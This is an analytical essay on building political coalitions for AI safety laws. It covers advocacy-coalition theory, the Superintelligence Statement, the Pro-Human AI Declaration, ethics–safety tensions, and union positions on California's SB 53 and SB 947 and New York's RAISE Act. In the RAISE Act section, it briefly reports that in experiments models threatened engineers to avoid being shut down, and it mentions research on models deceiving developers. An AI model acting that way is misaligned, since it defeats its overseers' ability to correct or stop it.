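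A campaign can honestly lead with a benefit that isn't its main reason for supporting a law, as long as the benefit is real. It can tell parents that an audit law will protect their children if the audits would do that, but it misleads them if it knows the law would do little for children. Coalition partners deserve a fuller explanation than a slogan gives the public, because they lend the campaign their names. At least two children's groups left OpenAI's campaign committee when they learned who was paying for it, and partners could also leave a campaign if they discovered an aim it hadn't disclosed.

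Soares accepts that the issues overlap and that campaigners can build support by pointing out the overlap. So he and Sherman disagree mostly about whether campaigners can put off warning about extinction.

### Signs of a poor fit

A campaign can repair a poor fit by changing the bill as well as the message, for instance by adding help for workers to a law on testing. Several signs suggest that it needs to:

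- Someone could believe every word of the message and still reasonably vote against the bill.
- A cheaper measure would satisfy the people whom the message alarms. If parental controls would be enough for most of the parents, companies will offer parental controls.
- Opponents can repeat the message without changing their position, as technology companies do with child safety and opponents of regulation do with China.
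- The bill exempts a developer whose models worry the campaign, or covers only products on public sale when the campaign fears models still inside the laboratory.
- Supporters would have no way to tell, two years later, whether the law was working.
- The campaign would be embarrassed if its partners read its private explanation of why it wants the bill.

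## Working out who joins and who leaves

Once a campaign has chosen its message and its bill, it needs organizations that will fight for them. Many groups agree that people should stay in control of AI, but fewer will lobby for a particular law, and fewer still will turn down something they want in order to stay with their partners. Political scientists have studied such alliances for decades, often in environmental and welfare policy, and their work helps predict which ones will last.

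### Shared beliefs and alliances of convenience

Paul Sabatier, an American political scientist, introduced the advocacy coalition framework in 1988. It explains alliances by what their members believe, and it sorts beliefs into three levels, as Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues (2025) describe in *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation*:

- Deep core beliefs are basic values that apply to every issue, such as the importance of individual freedom.
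- Policy core beliefs concern one field. In AI, they include how serious the dangers are and whether companies should write their own rules.
- Secondary beliefs concern methods, such as who should audit a model.

The framework predicts that organizations will work together if they share policy core beliefs. Deep values are too general to predict alliances on a single issue, and opinions about methods change too easily. Groups with different goals can still form a coalition of convenience, but in *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies*, Satoh, Gronow and colleagues (2025) expect such coalitions to be short-lived. On this theory, a church and an AI safety group can work together despite disagreeing about religion and the use of auditors, as long as both think AI companies should not police themselves.

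In 1995, Edella Schlager objected that shared beliefs don't explain why anyone does the work of coordinating. It takes time and money, and each group is tempted to leave the lobbying to others. Some later research supports her. Organizations in Sweden widely opposed more fracking, but they worked in scattered clusters and never formed one coalition. Campaigners who treat agreement in AI polls as an existing alliance could end up in the same position. Wesche and colleagues found that groups also choose partners who have money, expertise or access to powerful people, and that an introduction from somebody several groups trust helps.

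Self-interest can hold an alliance together too. Pechmann and Hinkel (2026), in *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, studied the 1.6 million tonnes of Second World War munitions dumped in German waters. For years, the pursuit of money and influence helped prevent a systematic cleanup. Policy changed after those interests aligned with environmental goals. So a union that joins a campaign for an AI testing bill mainly to protect its members' jobs may be a good partner for as long as the bill serves both purposes.

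Coalitions also differ by country. Satoh and colleagues compared climate policy in nine countries and found that groups stuck more closely to like-minded partners in majoritarian systems, where a single party tends to hold power. Britain is the classic case. The United States fits less neatly because its states have so much power.

### Why an unlikely ally is worth more

Phinney (2017), in *Strange Bedfellows*, argues that groups representing poor Americans make up for their lack of resources by lobbying with very different partners. The book examines the years before the 1996 welfare reform, when abortion opponents and liberal women's groups both opposed a "family cap", which would have denied extra money to mothers who had another child while on welfare. The Senate took the cap out of its bill in 1995, and the final law left the choice to the states. The allies succeeded on this provision,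 but the law still cut welfare heavily, and advocates for the poor lost most of the wider fight.

A legislator learns more from an unlikely ally's endorsement than from a predictable one's. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a testing bill is sound, and a group that likes nearly all regulation supports 90% of sound bills and 80% of bad ones. That group's endorsement raises the legislator's estimate only to 53%, and a second endorsement from a similar group raises it to 56%. If the second endorsement comes instead from a group that supports half of sound bills and a tenth of bad ones, the estimate rises to 85%. These figures assume that the groups judged the bill independently. If one donor paid for both endorsements, the legislator learns much less.

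Committee chairs also have a practical reason to notice a diverse coalition's support. According to LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, time on a committee's agenda is scarce, and such support is an early sign that a bill could advance because the coalition can reach legislators from many kinds of districts.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, examined 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries and found that diversity can also do harm. Diverse coalitions succeeded more often than uniform ones on issues that had attracted many lobbyists, but less often on issues that had attracted few. Diverse groups find it harder to work together, and legislators have less reason to reward broad support when an issue gets little attention. Junk measured attention among lobbyists, who follow the main AI bills closely even though AI is not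 a priority for most voters. A broad alliance should therefore help more with a prominent bill on frontier testing than with an obscure one on technical standards.

Some legislators may take an unlikely ally as a warning. Love found in *Party Differences in Response to Interest Group Signals*, a thesis on Congress, that Democrats were less likely to cosponsor a bill when the groups behind it were ideologically diverse. If that holds for AI, an endorsement from a famous conservative could win Republican votes but lose Democratic ones. Dodyk questions the idea that coalitions work by giving legislators more information, and argues that they can succeed because their members have to provide less. If so, a joint letter may be useful partly because it hides the signers' disagreements.

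### How committed is an ally?

The scale below orders forms of support roughly by how much an organization gives up. It separates organizations that would give something up from those that only lent their names, which a list of supporters doesn't do.

| Commitment | What it costs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing a statement | Some explaining to members | Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both calling for a ban on superintelligence |
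| Endorsing a bill | Responsibility for its actual wording | Microsoft backing the GAIN AI Act |
| Lobbying for it | Staff time and goodwill with legislators | ARI and American Compass urging the Senate to keep that act in the defense bill |
| Spending money | Money for the organization's other work | The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign of up to $8 million |
| Giving up a priority | Something the members wanted | A union backing a testing law that has no money for laid-off workers (invented) |
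| Refusing a separate deal | A gain the organization could have had alone | A union turning down retraining money because the offer drops testing (invented) |

The order varies by organization. A rich foundation may find it easier to spend a million dollars than to appear beside a politician its staff despise. Microsoft gave up little by endorsing the act, since it buys a lot of chips and stood to gain. It helps to ask what each organization could have had by staying out.

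### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that development can proceed safely and controllably. By July 2026, the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by Ekō, a progressive campaign group.

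The first signers were an unusual mix. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* named the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed from the American right, as did Democrats such as Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

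The introduction to the statement lists several harms: people becoming economically obsolete, losses of freedom and dignity, national security risks, and possible extinction. The demand itself mentions none of them, so someone worried about jobs and someone worried about extinction can both sign it without agreeing on why it is needed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and courts and legislatures routinely rely on such agreements.

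The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although all three had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction. This statement would have stopped work their companies were doing, whereas the earlier one required no action from them. Other people objected that the statement was vague. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought nobody could turn it into policy. It doesn't specify, for example, who decides that scientists agree or how anyone would stop a laboratory in another country.

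Several signers, including Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio, later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Two politicians on the left proposed the bill to ban superintelligence eleven months after the statement. Signing the statement didn't commit anyone to support that bill, which includes a new agency and prison sentences, and a conservative could reasonably want the ban without the agency.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

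The declaration came out of a much more deliberate attempt to build an alliance. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an article from The Verge, describes about 90 people arriving at a New Orleans hotel that January without knowing who else had been invited. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives and progressive organizers. The Future of Life Institute invited them, acting as the kind of go-between that Wesche and colleagues found important.

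On March 4, 2026, the institute published the result. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, lists supporters including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. By July, more than 900 people and 313 organizations had endorsed it.

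The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies. It repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence almost word for word. It also calls for off switches, independent oversight of highly autonomous systems, tests of whether chatbots make users suicidal, legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. It opposes ever granting AI systems legal personhood.

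The declaration combines the extinction and child-safety frames with older complaints about monopoly and lost liberty. It gives jobs less space than the number of unions among its signers would suggest. The preamble warns that AI will replace people in most jobs, but the institute wrote the preamble alone. The principles say that people should share AI's benefits broadly and that changes to work need democratic support. None mentions layoffs, wages or collective bargaining. They also leave out data centers, which divide unions, and racial and other discrimination, a central concern of many civil-rights groups. These omissions probably made it easier for Christian conservatives and progressives to sign the same document, but the signers may disagree over a bill that addresses these issues.

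Signers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) endorse only "the spirit" of its principles, so they can disagree about many of the specifics. The signers listed online include Mustafa Suleyman, who in November 2025 announced a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He may believe his team can meet the declaration's conditions. Either way, his signature doesn't show that he would support a law stopping the team's work.

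Supporters have also described the declaration differently to their own audiences. At its launch, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Ekō's petition, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), presents the declaration as a fight against billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and a later version aims for a million signatures. A broad alliance should work this way up to a point, since each group knows how to talk to its own members. But a conservative donor who reads that AI companies are risking everything to make the rich "even more filthy rich" may doubt that he belongs in the alliance.

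The organizer, the Future of Life Institute, has done most of the spending. Its advertising campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Legislators who see the institute's name on the invitation, the preamble and the advertisements could reasonably ask how independent the other endorsements are. A union that paid for its own advertisement, or lobbied for the liability clause with its own staff, would be stronger evidence of independent support than another hundred endorsements.

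### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

In September 2026, more than 50 organizations announced a coalition. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes members from technology, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. Project Liberty, founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, sits on the steering committee with the Future of Life Institute, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

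The Pro-Human AI Coalition has its own chief executive and plans to work in five areas: coordinating policy at state, federal and international level, designing safer AI systems, bringing together countries other than the United States and China, testing messages that move people "from concern to action", and creating demand for better products. Having permanent staff addresses Schlager's objection, because someone now has the job of arranging the meetings.

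The coalition is broader than the declaration in some ways, with members that include the Atlantic Council, which is a foreign-policy think tank, and ARI, which helped lead the fight over chip exports. It is narrower in others, since no union, church or conservative group sits on the steering committee, and neither the AFL-CIO nor the American Federation of Teachers is listed by name as a member. Foundations and research institutes agree with one another more easily than unions and churches do, but they bring fewer voters. The coalition names no bill in its five areas of work, so it's too early to say what any member would give up for the others.

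### AI ethics and AI safety researchers

The organizations most likely to share the safety movement's distrust of AI companies have often refused to associate with it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major on the harms of language models. Within days, the four published a reply rejecting the letter.

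They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking AI-generated media. They objected mainly that it focused on hypothetical powerful minds and ignored what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They thought the warnings made the products sound more capable than they were. They also objected to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, which had influenced many of the people and donors behind AI safety. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later argued that the enthusiasm for building superhuman AI, and some of the fear of it, came from the same family of ideas, rooted in eugenics.

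Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously. The letter did include questions about propaganda and lost jobs, as well as calls for audits, liability and new regulators, which many ethics researchers also wanted. Experiments have since found little sign that stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. People who expect a catastrophe within their lifetimes can also worry about it without accepting longtermism.

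These replies are stronger against the argument about distraction than against the one about power. An ethics researcher could accept them all and still object that a small, wealthy movement with close ties to AI companies was deciding which harms mattered. The two sides agreed that companies should not regulate themselves, but disagreed about which problem was most serious and whom to trust with it; all three are policy core beliefs in Sabatier's terms.

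Cooperation has grown mostly around particular laws. In 2024, the youth group Encode and the lobbying arms of the Center for AI Safety and Economic Security California sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive models. Newsom vetoed it. Encode and the Economic Security group then sponsored SB 53, which he signed in 2025. Sponsoring another bill after a veto shows more commitment than signing a statement. Economic Security California, which works mainly on incomes and corporate power, also signed a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute, along with Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, Data & Society and EPIC.

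Meredith Whittaker, who cofounded AI Now and runs the messaging service Signal, argued in 2023 that the real danger was the corporations controlling AI, not conscious machines. In 2026 she signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. She could sign without changing her mind because the declaration devotes as much space to corporate power and liability as to runaway systems. Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Center for Countering Digital Hate also signed, as did PauseAI and ControlAI.

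That is still a long way from a merger. Amba Kak, who helps to run the AI Now Institute, says in an interview on its site that policy work will fail unless people build power from below, and that AI has to matter to people's "material lives". A campaign could win over more ethics groups by adding protections against discrimination and surveillance at work to its demands. It would then have to find out which of its conservative partners could accept them.

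### The argument over a mass movement

Kak's view raises the question of whether AI safety groups should try to organize the public at all. In September 2025, Leicht urged them not to, partly because a movement can't easily change its demands as the technology changes. By then, a movement built around stopping at GPT-4's level, or around limits on training above 10²⁵ calculations, would have been defending outdated rules.

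Leicht expected other causes to take over such a movement, because anger at technology companies is easier to organize than worry about technical risk. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI, has the same fear. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he predicts that people who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, citing arguments about data centers' water use as an example. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, replies that correcting people about data centers hurts the safety movement more than it helps, because they hear it as contempt. Nguyen may be right about the water, but unlike most safety groups, residents who have organized against a data center already know how to fill a town meeting.

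Leicht's most distinctive objection is that donor funding can make public opposition look inauthentic. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a proposed block on state AI laws from a larger bill, and he thinks public opposition counted because it looked spontaneous. Once opponents could trace calls and protests to AI safety donors, they could dismiss genuine anger along with the organized kind. Legislators care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of what millions think, and funded activism is weaker evidence of that.

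ControlAI shows both the appeal and the risk of paying for attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. But opponents will call even openly labeled sponsorship a fake grassroots campaign, though it isn't one. The view counts also don't show whether anyone phoned a legislator.

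People building a movement answer that quiet lobbying has failed too. Safety advocates helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, wants to welcome anyone who supports the group's proposed pause, whatever worries them about AI. Members then agree on a policy even if they fear different things. This rule also limits the takeover Leicht predicts, as long as leaders are willing to turn away people who want something else.

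The Superintelligence Statement, published a month after Leicht's essay, also gave the movement a demand that doesn't depend on a particular model or amount of computing. Leicht had compared AI safety unfavorably with the Brexit campaign, which united very different people around one goal. But Brexit is an awkward precedent because its supporters won the vote and then spent years fighting over what they had voted for. People who want a ban on superintelligence could do the same over its definition.

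Both sides worry about extremists. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone linked to Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates when the public can tell them apart, but he doubts the public could, because the same donors may fund both. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab points to Insulate Britain, whose supporters blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but the lab credits the protests with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Rogers agrees that violence can discredit a whole movement.

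Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing public support. That alliance held together, but it took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, to ban the trade and about three more decades to end slavery itself. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't wait that long, so they have more reason than the abolitionists did to start with organizations that already have members. That strategy is close to Leicht's preference for narrow groups.

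## Labor unions and AI safety researchers

Labor unions have members and paid organizers, which most AI safety groups lack. They represent about 16 million American workers, according to NYU Wagner (2025), and the AFL-CIO has a federation in every state. If unions lobbied for frontier AI laws as hard as they lobby over wages, those laws would be much more likely to pass. Their support so far has been more modest. Unions endorsed both of California's main frontier AI bills, and one union president campaigned for New York's. AI safety groups did not support unions in return on two union bills about AI that went before a California Senate committee in April 2026.

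### Who supported which bill in California

California is a good place to check because legislative staff publish bill analyses that list supporters and opponents. An organization usually gets onto a list by sending a letter, so the lists show who took a position on an actual bill, but not who went on to lobby for it. Staff compile the lists at different stages, so an organization missing from a later list hasn't necessarily changed its mind.

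SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, be able to shut a model down, and eventually pass outside audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis, from April, lists 41 supporters, and the only union is a district council of the Iron Workers. The California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis, from June, lists 39, and the only union is SEIU California, which represents service and public employees. Most of the other supporters were AI safety groups, startups and investors. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill later, and a group of performers wrote to Governor Newsom that it was about protecting everyone, not just artists, but he vetoed it.

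Unions gave more support to SB 53, the narrower bill that replaced SB 1047 in 2025. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) analysis lists 48 supporters, including SEIU California, the Iron Workers' council and the California Federation of Labor Unions, the AFL-CIO's state federation. The list also includes research organizations such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The eight opponents in the analysis are all business groups. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May and the final one 29 to 8 in September, and Governor Newsom signed it later that month.

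Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, a union bill known as "No Robo Bosses" that would have restricted employers' use of software to manage workers. He thought it was too broad, objecting, for example, to a limit on using customer ratings. He also wanted to first see how well new privacy regulations worked.

The federation came back in 2026 with two bills. *SB 947* (2026), by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, covers both bills and their supporters. The bill SB 947 revives much of SB 7. It would bar employers from disciplining or firing someone based on software alone, and would require a human reviewer to investigate independently whenever software had helped with the decision. SB 951 would require 90 days' notice before AI or other automation eliminated the jobs of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less.

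| Bill | Sponsors | Unions in support | AI safety groups in support | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (2024), frontier AI | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode, Economic Security group | Iron Workers' council, SEIU California, SAG-AFTRA | Many | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025), frontier AI | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security group | State labor federation, SEIU California, Iron Workers' council | Many | Signed |
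| SB 947 (2026), automated discipline and firing | State labor federation | 18 unions and labor councils | None | In committee in April 2026 |
| SB 951 (2026), notice of automation | State labor federation | 15 unions and labor councils | None | In committee in April 2026 |

No union is listed as opposing either frontier bill. Several unions that supported SB 947, including those of teachers, firefighters and auto workers, are not on SB 53's list of supporters, although the federation represents many of them. The outside groups that helped the unions in 2026 focused mostly on privacy or fairness in the technology economy. One of them, TechEquity Action, supported SB 53 and both union bills, so it is better placed than most to introduce unions and AI safety researchers to each other.

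### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature doesn't attach lists like these to its bills, so the record of union positions on the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, comes from unions' public statements. The clearest endorsement came from Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a union of state employees. In *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), he and Alex Bores, the Assembly member who cosponsored the act, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

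In their article, Bores and Spence warn that AI models can help people make viruses and that, in experiments, models have threatened engineers to avoid being shut down. They compare the act to inspections for asbestos and lead, and say that protecting the public is the basic job of any public employee. They don't mention layoffs. So a union leader can argue for frontier oversight on safety grounds without first making it about jobs, at least when the union's members work for the state.

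Other unions kept more distance. In May 2025, the RAISE Act was one of seven bills in a package that also included worker protections. The New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (2025) records that the state AFL-CIO and the Public Employees Federation attended the launch. Mario Cilento, the AFL-CIO's state president, thanked the sponsors of a different bill, on automated decisions by government agencies. The Public Employees Federation's representative also talked about decisions and jobs in public services.

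The New York State AFL-CIO's *Protecting Workers from the Negative Job Impact of Artificial Intelligence* lists the federation's AI policy priorities, including limits on electronic monitoring, notice of layoffs caused by AI, and a 2% tax on companies that use AI to replace 15 or more employees. The list does not include the RAISE Act.

Some people presented the RAISE Act as a labor law. In *Urge Governor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025), the arts group Dance/NYC told dancers that they needed AI safeguards to protect their creative labor from theft. The act is about severe risks from the largest AI systems, so a dancer who supported it to prevent such theft might be disappointed.

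Hochul agreed to sign the act in December 2025 after insisting on major changes. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she proposed replacing the whole text with wording from California's weaker law, but legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. The final law still requires the largest developers to have safety protocols for severe risks (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)).

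### What each side wants

Unions mostly want to regulate employers. They ask whether software set a nurse's pay or fired a delivery driver, and whether anyone will hear the worker's appeal. AI safety groups want to regulate developers, and ask whether a model can resist being turned off or help someone make a weapon, and whether the company would tell anyone.

Unions and AI safety researchers also use the law differently. SB 947 would let a union and an employer replace its rules with their own, as long as their contract clearly waived the rules and protected workers from management by algorithm. This would give the union more bargaining power. But nobody could sensibly bargain away a test for whether a model helps make a pathogen, because the people at risk take no part in the bargaining.

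Unions and AI safety researchers both say that humans should stay in control. The California federation ends its case for SB 947 by promising that technology will remain "a tool controlled by humans", by which it means that a person should decide who gets fired. In its letter on SB 951, the federation goes further and calls AI an "existential threat to human workers, government revenue, and society". The letter describes mass unemployment in language similar to that of the extinction frame, and its remedy is better data about layoffs.

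Some demands overlap more than the slogans do:

- **Whistleblowers.** SB 53 stops frontier developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks, and the state's Labor Commissioner has a role in enforcing this. Unions have long defended workers who report dangers, though few AI researchers belong to one.
- **Incident reports.** Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Unions know this approach from workplace accidents, since federal rules give employers eight hours to report a death.
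- **Liability.** SB 947 would let a worker or union sue for damages. SB 53 relies on state penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Both sides want companies to pay for harm, but they haven't agreed on who should be able to take them to court.
- **Disclosure.** SB 951 would make employers name the AI system that replaced their workers and the company behind it. Safety researchers could use those records to see how quickly powerful systems are taking over real work.

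Union concerns about worker data could also affect AI development. A 2026 California bill, AB 2027, would bar employers and their suppliers from using data about workers to train AI that replaces them. The bill would restrict training data but not model capabilities. Unlike most workplace bills, though, it would give inspectors a reason to ask developers where their training data came from.

### The AFL-CIO, the teachers and the actors

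The national AFL-CIO set up its Tech Institute in 2021 to give unions more say in how employers and companies develop and use new technology. In December 2023, the AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft, which agreed to teach union leaders about AI and to hear workers' views while developing the technology. The program the AFL-CIO launched in October 2025 covers bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, training, copyright, and a role for workers in AI research. Testing frontier models is not one of the program's main aims, but a campaign could present such tests as part of its call for transparency and accountability.

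The Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and SAG-AFTRA all signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. In July 2025, the AFT had accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy that aims to train 400,000 teachers to use AI over five years. This made its position slightly awkward, because the declaration calls for criminal penalties for some AI executives, who might include the leaders of those companies.

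The union can reasonably argue that teachers will have to deal with AI anyway, and that many would rather learn from a program their union helps to run than from a company's sales staff. The money also didn't stop the AFT from signing the declaration, though a bill that one of its three funders was fighting would be a harder test of its independence.

SAG-AFTRA has more experience than most unions in confronting companies over their use of AI. Its 118-day strike in 2023 won rules on consent and payment when studios make digital copies of actors. It then pursued similar protections in law. *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*, from the New York City Central Labor Council, describes two of them. One requires consent before anyone uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film or similar work, and the other requires advertisers to disclose synthetic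 performers.

Unions have worked together closely on bills like these. The Teamsters, who left the AFL-CIO in 2005, lobbied alongside its New York federation for entertainment bills in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Protecting NY Entertainers Gain Key Labor Support* (2024). NABET-CWA's *AI Legislative Victory Close for CWA Political Activists* credits writers', directors', actors' and journalists' unions with helping to get the legislature to pass a bill that would require news organizations to disclose when they use AI to generate content. The alliance was broad for labor, but the only allies the NABET-CWA article names are unions.

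The Teamsters' own priority is driverless vehicles. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed Teamsters-backed bills to require a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. New York's AFL-CIO likewise opposes dropping the rule that a live operator must control a vehicle. AI safety groups were not prominent in the campaign, even though the argument is partly about crashes. The trucks run on specialized systems, and most safety researchers study catastrophes far more severe than a truck crash.

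### Building trades and data centers

Data centers are the issue most likely to set unions against one another. A large site can employ thousands of electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers for several years, often on union terms, but it needs far fewer people once it opens. Building-trades unions have therefore supported data center construction, and their leaders often speak in favor of projects at hearings where residents speak against them. In 2025, Google agreed to help fund the training of 100,000 electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices through a program that the electricians' union runs with contractors.

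Other unions have less to gain from data centers. Office workers don't get jobs building them, and employers may use the AI that runs in them to replace those workers. Residents and environmental groups have led the opposition so far, but unions of office workers, teachers or nurses have reasons to join them. If they did, the AFL-CIO would have member unions on both sides and would probably avoid the subject, as the Pro-Human AI Declaration does.

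AI threatens some union members' jobs but gives others plenty of overtime, which complicates the job-loss frame. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill would stop data center construction until workers have safeguards, so construction unions would give up work now in return for protections that mostly benefit other people.

The Iron Workers' support for SB 1047 and SB 53 shows that building trades unions can accept oversight of AI models. Neither bill would have blocked construction, and both included CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that could have created some extra work. These unions would find it much harder to support a pause in training frontier models, since companies build the largest data centers partly to train new models. An AI safety group that asks for a pause should expect opposition from electricians as well as from the companies that hire them.

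### Signatures and joint work

Unions and AI safety groups have many shared endorsements but little documented joint work. None of the four California bills had both a union and an AI safety group as sponsors. The closest link between the two on the frontier bills was the Economic Security group, which sponsored both of them but is not mainly an AI safety group. When the Secure AI Project wrote to legislators in support of SB 53, its cosigners were technology equity groups.

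The Pro-Human AI Declaration involved more contact between unions and AI safety groups than most joint statements require. According to Hardin, its supporters wrote it over several in-person workshops, so people from unions and the Future of Life Institute had a chance to argue over the wording directly. But it is still a list of principles, and it has not led to a bill sponsored by both a union and a safety group.

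The article by Bores and Spence is joint work on a frontier bill, but between a union and a legislator rather than a union and safety researchers. Bores became the main link between the labor and AI safety movements in New York when he ran for Congress in 2026. CWA District 1, part of the Communications Workers of America, endorsed him and noted that he was "raised in a CWA household". After wealthy opponents of AI regulation spent millions against him, the New York State AFL-CIO (2026) said these opponents could not match the thousands of volunteer hours that union members would give.

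Union members gave their own time to help Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier AI law. But the federation said it backed him for his record on bills that benefit working people, including bills on AI's negative effects. It might well have backed him even if he had never sponsored the RAISE Act.

Unions and safety groups have also opposed the same federal attempt to block state AI laws. The AFL-CIO and 32 national labor organizations sent senators their own letter against it (NYC CLC's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*).

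### Why they don't work together more

One common explanation is that unions and safety researchers worry about different time frames. A union contract usually lasts a few years, and a leader who spends dues on a danger that may never arrive has to justify this to members who want a raise. Safety researchers think that waiting for clear evidence of a catastrophe would mean acting too late.

Money could be another obstacle. Some of the largest donors to AI safety have invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, for instance, cofounded the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large funding round. A union organizer might reasonably wonder whether a movement funded by investors in AI companies would support workers against those companies. But the AFT has accepted AI companies' money for its academy, so not all unions reject such ties on principle.

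AI researchers and unions also have few personal ties. Few researchers have ever belonged to a union, and few union officials have worked in AI. Wesche and colleagues found that groups choose partners through people they trust, which suggests that personal ties matter. The CWA's warmth toward Bores is a small example.

If these explanations were enough, we would expect unions to be reluctant, yet in California it was the unions that endorsed the other group's bills. A fourth explanation, the political risk of each endorsement, fits the record better. SB 53, a frontier bill, had eight listed opponents and affected a handful of rich companies. SB 947, a workplace bill, had 36, including grocers, farmers, school administrators, counties, Uber and Lyft. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed all four bills. A union that endorses a frontier bill therefore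 makes few new enemies, while a safety group that endorses a workplace bill could make dozens, including some that don't object to testing AI models.

An open alliance with organized labor might also make it harder for safety groups to win Republican votes. Republican senators joined the unanimous vote for the early version of SB 53. Safety researchers' expertise wouldn't help much with a workplace bill, either, because studying whether models deceive their developers gives a researcher no special authority on shift scheduling.

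Opponents of SB 947 raised substantial objections that a new ally would have to answer. Business groups complained that the duty to investigate would apply whether software had contributed 1% or 99% of a decision. Local governments said public employees could already appeal under their union contracts. Uber and Lyft argued that customer ratings help protect passengers, and that the bill would conflict with existing rules for drivers.

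Competition for a governor's approval may matter as well. In 2025, Newsom signed the safety bill and vetoed the union one within two weeks of each other, which let him act on AI without upsetting most employers. He might have made the same decisions even if the two groups had campaigned together. But they campaigned separately, and neither had promised to object if he satisfied only the other.

This evidence comes mainly from one state, and a letter of support takes little effort. Unions may be more reluctant than the lists suggest when a campaign asks them for money or staff. Even so, AI safety groups that want more from unions could start by supporting a workplace bill they already agree with. The New York State AFL-CIO's *Legislative Alert* (2026) describes a suitable one, which would require employers with 50 or more workers to publish yearly reports on how AI affects their workforce.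 Researchers who track AI's progress would want that information anyway.

### The BlueGreen Alliance

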